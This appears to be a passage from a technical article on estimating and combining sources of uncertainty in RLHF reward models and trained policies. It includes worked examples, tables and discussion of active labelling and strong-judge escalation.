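No published experiment varies the raters, the reward-model seed and the policy-training seed together, so a developer has to estimate each row of the uncertainty budget separately. Formulas, the rater bootstrap and ensembles each cover some of the rows.

| | Formulas | Rater bootstrap | Seed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources it captures | Label sampling, and the choice of raters with the sandwich formula | Label sampling and the choice of raters, plus seeds if every refit has a new one | Reward-model seed |
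| Sources it misses | Seeds, changes in the features | Opinions that nobody in the pool holds | Label sampling, choice of raters |
| Main assumptions | Fixed features, training that reaches the lowest loss, nearly straight-line effects | Raters are independent draws from the population of interest | Members differ as much as repeated training runs would |
| Training runs | One reward model | About 20 rater draws with 3 seeds each, and as many policies to measure behaviour directly | At least five reward models, or one with several heads |
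| Data needed | Features of the answers, and rater identifiers for the sandwich formula | Rater identifiers, preferably for dozens of raters | Labels only |
| Far from the training data | Uncertainty grows if the features are unusual, but is too small if they are not | Spread stays small if every refit makes the same mistake | Spread often grows, but its size depends on training settings |

The rater bootstrap and the seed ensemble complement each other, so crossing them, with the same few seeds for every draw of raters, covers the most of the budget. If that takes too much compute, the sandwich formula can replace the bootstrap. It holds the seed fixed, so a developer can add its variance to the ensemble's without counting anything twice. This combination misses only the possibility that other raters would have led the network to learn different features.

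No combination of the three methods detects every error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time, and examined the models' training data as a possible source. If nearly all raters share such a preference, it remains in every redraw and under every new seed, so the methods would miss it. Suppose all raters in the medical example overvalue declining by 0.2 points. The true reward gap is then −0.120 instead of 0.080, and with β at 0.2 the policy should decline 35% of the time, so its 60% rate is 25 percentage points too high.

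A wrong preference model is just as hard to detect. When people's preferences are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, all three methods can produce precise scores that match nobody's preferences. If the developer hasn't decided whose preferences count or what counts as a refusal, there is no single value to be uncertain about.

### A filled-in budget

Suppose the measurand is the probability that a policy trained with a given recipe will decline the medical question (reply A). Twenty raters gave 20 labels each and chose A 52% of the time. With β at 0.2, the policy chooses A with probability 0.60, and the sensitivity coefficient is 0.60 × 0.40/0.2, or 1.20.

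| Source | Basis | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution to probability of A | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label sampling | Formula | 0.100 | 1.20 | 0.120 | 19% |
| Differences between raters | Formula, with an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.1 | 0.138 | 1.20 | 0.166 | 37% |
| Reward-model seed | Assumed | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.180 | 44% |
| Policy-training seed | Assumed | 0.014 | 1 | 0.014 | Under 1% |
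| Training prompts, testing and judging | Not estimated | | | | |
| Errors shared by all raters | Not estimated | | | | |
| Total of the estimated rows | | | | 0.27 | 100% |

The label-sampling row gives the uncertainty that 400 independent labels would have. The rater row gives the additional uncertainty from taking 20 labels from each person, √(0.170² − 0.100²). The reward-model seed row assumes a neural reward model, because a linear model with one feature would reach the same gap with every seed.

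The straight-line formula gives a 95% range of 6% to 113% for the probability of A, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 100%. Converting the full distribution of the gap into probabilities avoids this. The three uncertainties in the gap combine to a standard deviation of 0.227, so the gap's 95% range is −0.365 to 0.525, which corresponds to a probability of A between about 14% and 93%. The standard deviation of that probability is about 22 percentage points instead of 27. The gap has a 36% chance of being negative, in which case the policy would choose B more often than A.

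The assumed contribution of the policy-training seed may be too small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when a model was retrained with only the seed changed, the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar, which covers only the sampling of test questions. With 600 test answers, that error bar would be 2 points here, so the seed might contribute 4 points instead of the assumed 1.4. The total would hardly change, because the reward is so uncertain. With clearer preferences or a larger β, the seed could matter much more.

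### Counting the same uncertainty twice

If a developer runs a rater bootstrap and gives every refit a fresh seed, the spread of the gap will be 0.227, which already includes variation from the raters, their labels and the seed. Adding 0.15 from a seed ensemble counts the seed's variation twice and raises the total to √(0.227² + 0.15²), or 0.272. The reported uncertainty of the policy's choice then rises from 27 to 33 points, although the process hasn't changed.

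Double counting also distorts each source's share of the variance. The bootstrap row would appear to contribute 70%, when raters and their labels account for 56%, and the developer might spend money on raters as a result. To correct this, the developer can subtract the ensemble's variance from the bootstrap's and take the square root, which gives √(0.227² − 0.15²), or 0.170. Crossing seeds with rater draws avoids the problem.

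*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) shows how badly a simpler design can misestimate each source's share of the variance. The researchers trained policies on reward functions that a language model wrote for simulated tasks. They first used ten training seeds with one reward function, then ten reward functions with one seed. The seeds appeared to account for 124% to 440% of the total variance and the reward functions for 44% to 153%. Shares above 100% are possible because the effect of a seed can depend on which reward function the researchers fixed.

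They therefore also trained policies on all 25 combinations of five reward functions and five seeds in four of the environments. A rater bootstrap with repeated seeds has the same crossed design. But with only one run per combination, they can't separate chance from any tendency of particular seeds to work better with particular reward functions.

### Checking a budget

A developer can test a budget by checking whether policies trained with new raters differ by about as much as it implies. JCGM recommends comparing an observed standard deviation with the predicted one, using only the components that could have contributed to the observed spread. For example, an unclear definition of refusal affects every policy alike, so it doesn't belong in the comparison.

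For the medical example, the developer would recruit several new groups of 20 people, have each person label 20 pairs, and train one policy per group with a fresh seed. The policies are easiest to compare by their log-odds of choosing A, which for an ideal policy equal the reward gap divided by β. The predicted standard deviation of these log-odds is 0.227/0.2, or 1.14 with the policy-training seed included.

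JCGM's approximation for the precision of a standard deviation implies that estimating one to within a relative margin m takes about 1 + 1/(2m²) runs. Because m is one standard uncertainty, the estimate will miss by more than m about a third of the time.

| Margin | Policies needed | Observed spreads consistent with a prediction of 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 0.18 to 2.18 |
| 25% | 9 | 0.59 to 1.68 |
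| 20% | 14 | 0.71 to 1.57 |
| 10% | 51 | 0.91 to 1.36 |

If the budget is correct, 95% of results should fall within the range in the last column. Testing three policies would therefore reveal only a very large mistake. If the developer had left out the row for raters, the budget would predict 0.90 instead of 1.14, and the developer would need about 30 policies to have an even chance of noticing.

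A more sensitive test uses the same seed for every group of raters. If the seed affects all the policies equally, the correct prediction is 0.85, while leaving the rater row out of the budget gives 0.50. The chance of noticing the omission is then one in two with six policies and about two in three with ten. New labels can change the effect of a seed, so a few repeated seeds are still useful.

The groups should contribute equal numbers of labels. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares policies trained on representative panels drawn from PRISM's raters with policies trained on the full pool. The paper warns that different training data can change the policy by different amounts over the same number of training steps.

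A successful check applies only to the behaviour the developer measured. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, models trained on women's toxicity ratings differed in toxicity from models trained on men's, but did not differ significantly in emotional awareness. The uncertainty in the row for raters may be large for refusals and negligible for spelling.

### What to buy next

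Once the rows have values, the developer can estimate what each possible improvement would achieve.

| Change | Uncertainty of the gap | Uncertainty of the probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.227 | 27 points |
| Ten times as many labels from the same 20 raters | 0.208 | 25 points |
| The same 400 labels, one each from 400 raters | 0.180 | 22 points |
| Average of five reward models with different seeds | 0.183 | 22 points |
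| 400 raters and five reward models | 0.120 | 15 points |
| β raised from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.227 | 14 points |

The 3,600 extra labels help least. Four more reward models help more than twice as much and would cost only $64, at the earlier figures of 8 GPU-hours per model and $2 per GPU-hour. Spreading the 400 labels over 400 people works equally well, but each new person needs recruiting, screening and instructions. If seeds and raters both matter, adding more of one soon leaves the other as the main source of uncertainty.

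Raising β adds no labelling cost and roughly halves the uncertainty in the policy. It also halves the effect of training, which moves the policy from 50% to 55% instead of 60%. Weaker optimisation therefore limits the damage from a wrong reward gap but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the gap itself. It may be the right choice until the developer can afford more raters.

None of these purchases reduces errors that all raters share, so it may be worth paying for expert checks before further reducing random uncertainty that is already small.

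### Labelling the uncertain pairs

A developer can also use uncertainty estimates to decide which pairs to label, which is called active labelling. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large gain from it. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from a nine-billion-parameter policy. They scored the answers with an ensemble of 100 small heads and requested a label for the pair on which the heads' choice probabilities varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

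Measuring disagreement in choice probabilities avoids wasting labels on obvious comparisons. If two heads give a pair reward gaps of −1 and 1, they predict that raters will choose the first answer 27% and 73% of the time, so a label would be informative. If the gaps are 4 and 6, the heads differ by just as much in reward, but they predict 98% and nearly 100%. In one example, where the answers describe a text's sentiment, the system prioritizes comparing "positive" with "Neutral" over comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment".

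Part of the gain came from updating the policy and reward model after every 64 labels, which also helped when the system chose pairs at random. The forecast that a million labels could match a billion is an extrapolation. More importantly for a budget, the labels came from a single simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the same simulator judged the results. Its choices were random but reflected a single set of preferences. In the medical example, even a tenfold gain in efficiency would reduce only the row for label sampling. With the same 20 raters, the total would fall from 27 to 25 points, the same as with ten times as many labels.

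Results with real raters give further reason for caution. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on simulated control tasks. Active selection often helped with artificial labels, but with crowdsourced human labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection. The paper leaves labels from several raters to future work.

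Choosing uncertain pairs may also improve the reward model without improving the policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, used an ensemble to select two of the answers, and asked an AI judge which was better. It used the labels to train a separate reward model and to train a policy with DPO.

| How the system chose pairs | Policy's average gain on four benchmarks | Reward model's gain in benchmark accuracy |
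|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| Largest uncertainty | 1.6 points | 29.7 points |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 points | 33.9 points |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as insignificant. By that standard, selecting pairs by uncertainty alone produced a worse policy than random selection and a reward model that was about as good. Selecting pairs with large predicted differences worked much better. With this method or a similar one, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave a better policy than 60,000 labels on random pairs. The advantage was smaller with two other training algorithms, which also worked well with enough random pairs.

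*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues the opposite, that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label. The two positions are compatible if the purposes differ. Labels on near-ties give the most information about a reward gap, so they may suit a developer who wants to shrink the budget. But each of these labels is nearly a coin toss, and DPO learns from each label directly, so a developer who wants the best policy for the money may need different pairs.

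Sometimes neither kind of selection is worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on policies of up to seven billion parameters, trained with DPO on fresh answers. The active method selected prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then answer pairs with a large difference in implied reward. It did not consistently improve win rates, and each round of labelling and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

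The clearest benefit of active selection was greater stability in one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With one reward model as judge, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average change was 0.1 points and the standard deviation was 0.4. Here active selection reduced chance variation between training runs more than it reduced the uncertainty from having few labels. Stability improved much less in the stronger models.

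### Asking a stronger judge

Uncertain comparisons can also go to a better judge during policy training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that compares two answers directly, which avoids the arbitrary constant in separate scores. Its final layer measures how far a pair is from the training data, using essentially the same quantity as the Laplace approximation. Pairs farther away than a chosen threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before it decides.

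| Benchmark | No pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent | All pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 87.3% | 91.6% (42.5% of pairs) | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench accuracy | 68.0% | 81.9% (44.1% of pairs) | 77.1% | 88.1% |

On both benchmarks, sending uncertain pairs to the judge worked better than sending the same number at random, so the uncertainty estimates helped identify where the model was wrong. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 54% to 78% for code but only from 91% to 93% for safety. Reasoning helps a judge identify the correct program more than it helps a judge decide whether an assistant should refuse.

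The effect on trained policies was smaller. With 18.3% of comparisons sent to the judge, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions, rose from 28.1% to 29.8%. Sending a similar share at random gave 28.5%, but sending 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, lower than sending none. Better labels on random pairs are unlikely to make a policy worse, so the results probably vary by a point or two by chance. The 1.7-point improvement is therefore uncertain.

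Adding such a judge reduces uncertainty about the reward model, but the judge's own mistakes now enter the policy, so the developer has to add a row for them to the budget. The developer should measure these mistakes on the hardest comparisons, since those are the ones the judge receives. A stronger judge cannot settle comparisons on which people really disagree. Xu and colleagues try to send the judge only unfamiliar pairs, and suggest that the most uncertain ones could go to people instead.

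### The danger of false precision

A budget can make an estimate look better supported than it is. In the medical example, two of the four values are assumptions, a third depends on an assumption, and two rows are empty, yet the total is given to two digits. Someone who sees only "0.27" may take it for a measurement. A developer who wants to release a policy also has a motive to assume small values and leave out inconvenient rows.

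JCGM warns that its framework "cannot substitute for critical thinking, intellectual honesty and professional skill". It also discourages unjustified precision. If an expert thinks there is a two-in-three chance that a value lies within some distance of an estimate, JCGM takes that distance as the standard uncertainty. A normal distribution would make it 3.3% larger, but the expert's judgement is too rough to justify that correction.

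However, leaving out the budget doesn't remove the assumptions. A developer who tests one policy on 1,200 answers and reports a rate of 60%, give or take 1.4 points, has assumed that raters, labels and reward-model seeds add no uncertainty. That 1.4-point margin is far more misleading than 27 points. The mistake seems to be common. Pandita and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 901 people in which 84% were unsure or unaware of the sources of variance in their models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* acknowledges that its developers had been comparing training recipes as though the noise between runs were zero.

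The objection applies more to the total than to the decisions a budget supports. The total would be 21 points if the reward-model seed contributed 0.05 to the gap instead of the assumed 0.15, and 41 points if it contributed 0.30. In both cases, spreading 400 labels over more people would help more than buying ten times as many labels from the same 20 people. But the choice between adding raters and training more seeds depends on the assumption. Averaging five reward models would barely lower the total if the seed contributed 0.05, but would lower it from 41 to 26 points if the seed contributed 0.30.

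JCGM advises collecting more data when a value based on assumed limits contributes much to the total. Here that means refitting the reward model with perhaps ten seeds before spending any money on raters. Until then, the developer should publish the range from 21 to 41 points instead of a single figure, and mark the missing rows "not estimated" so nobody reads them as zero.
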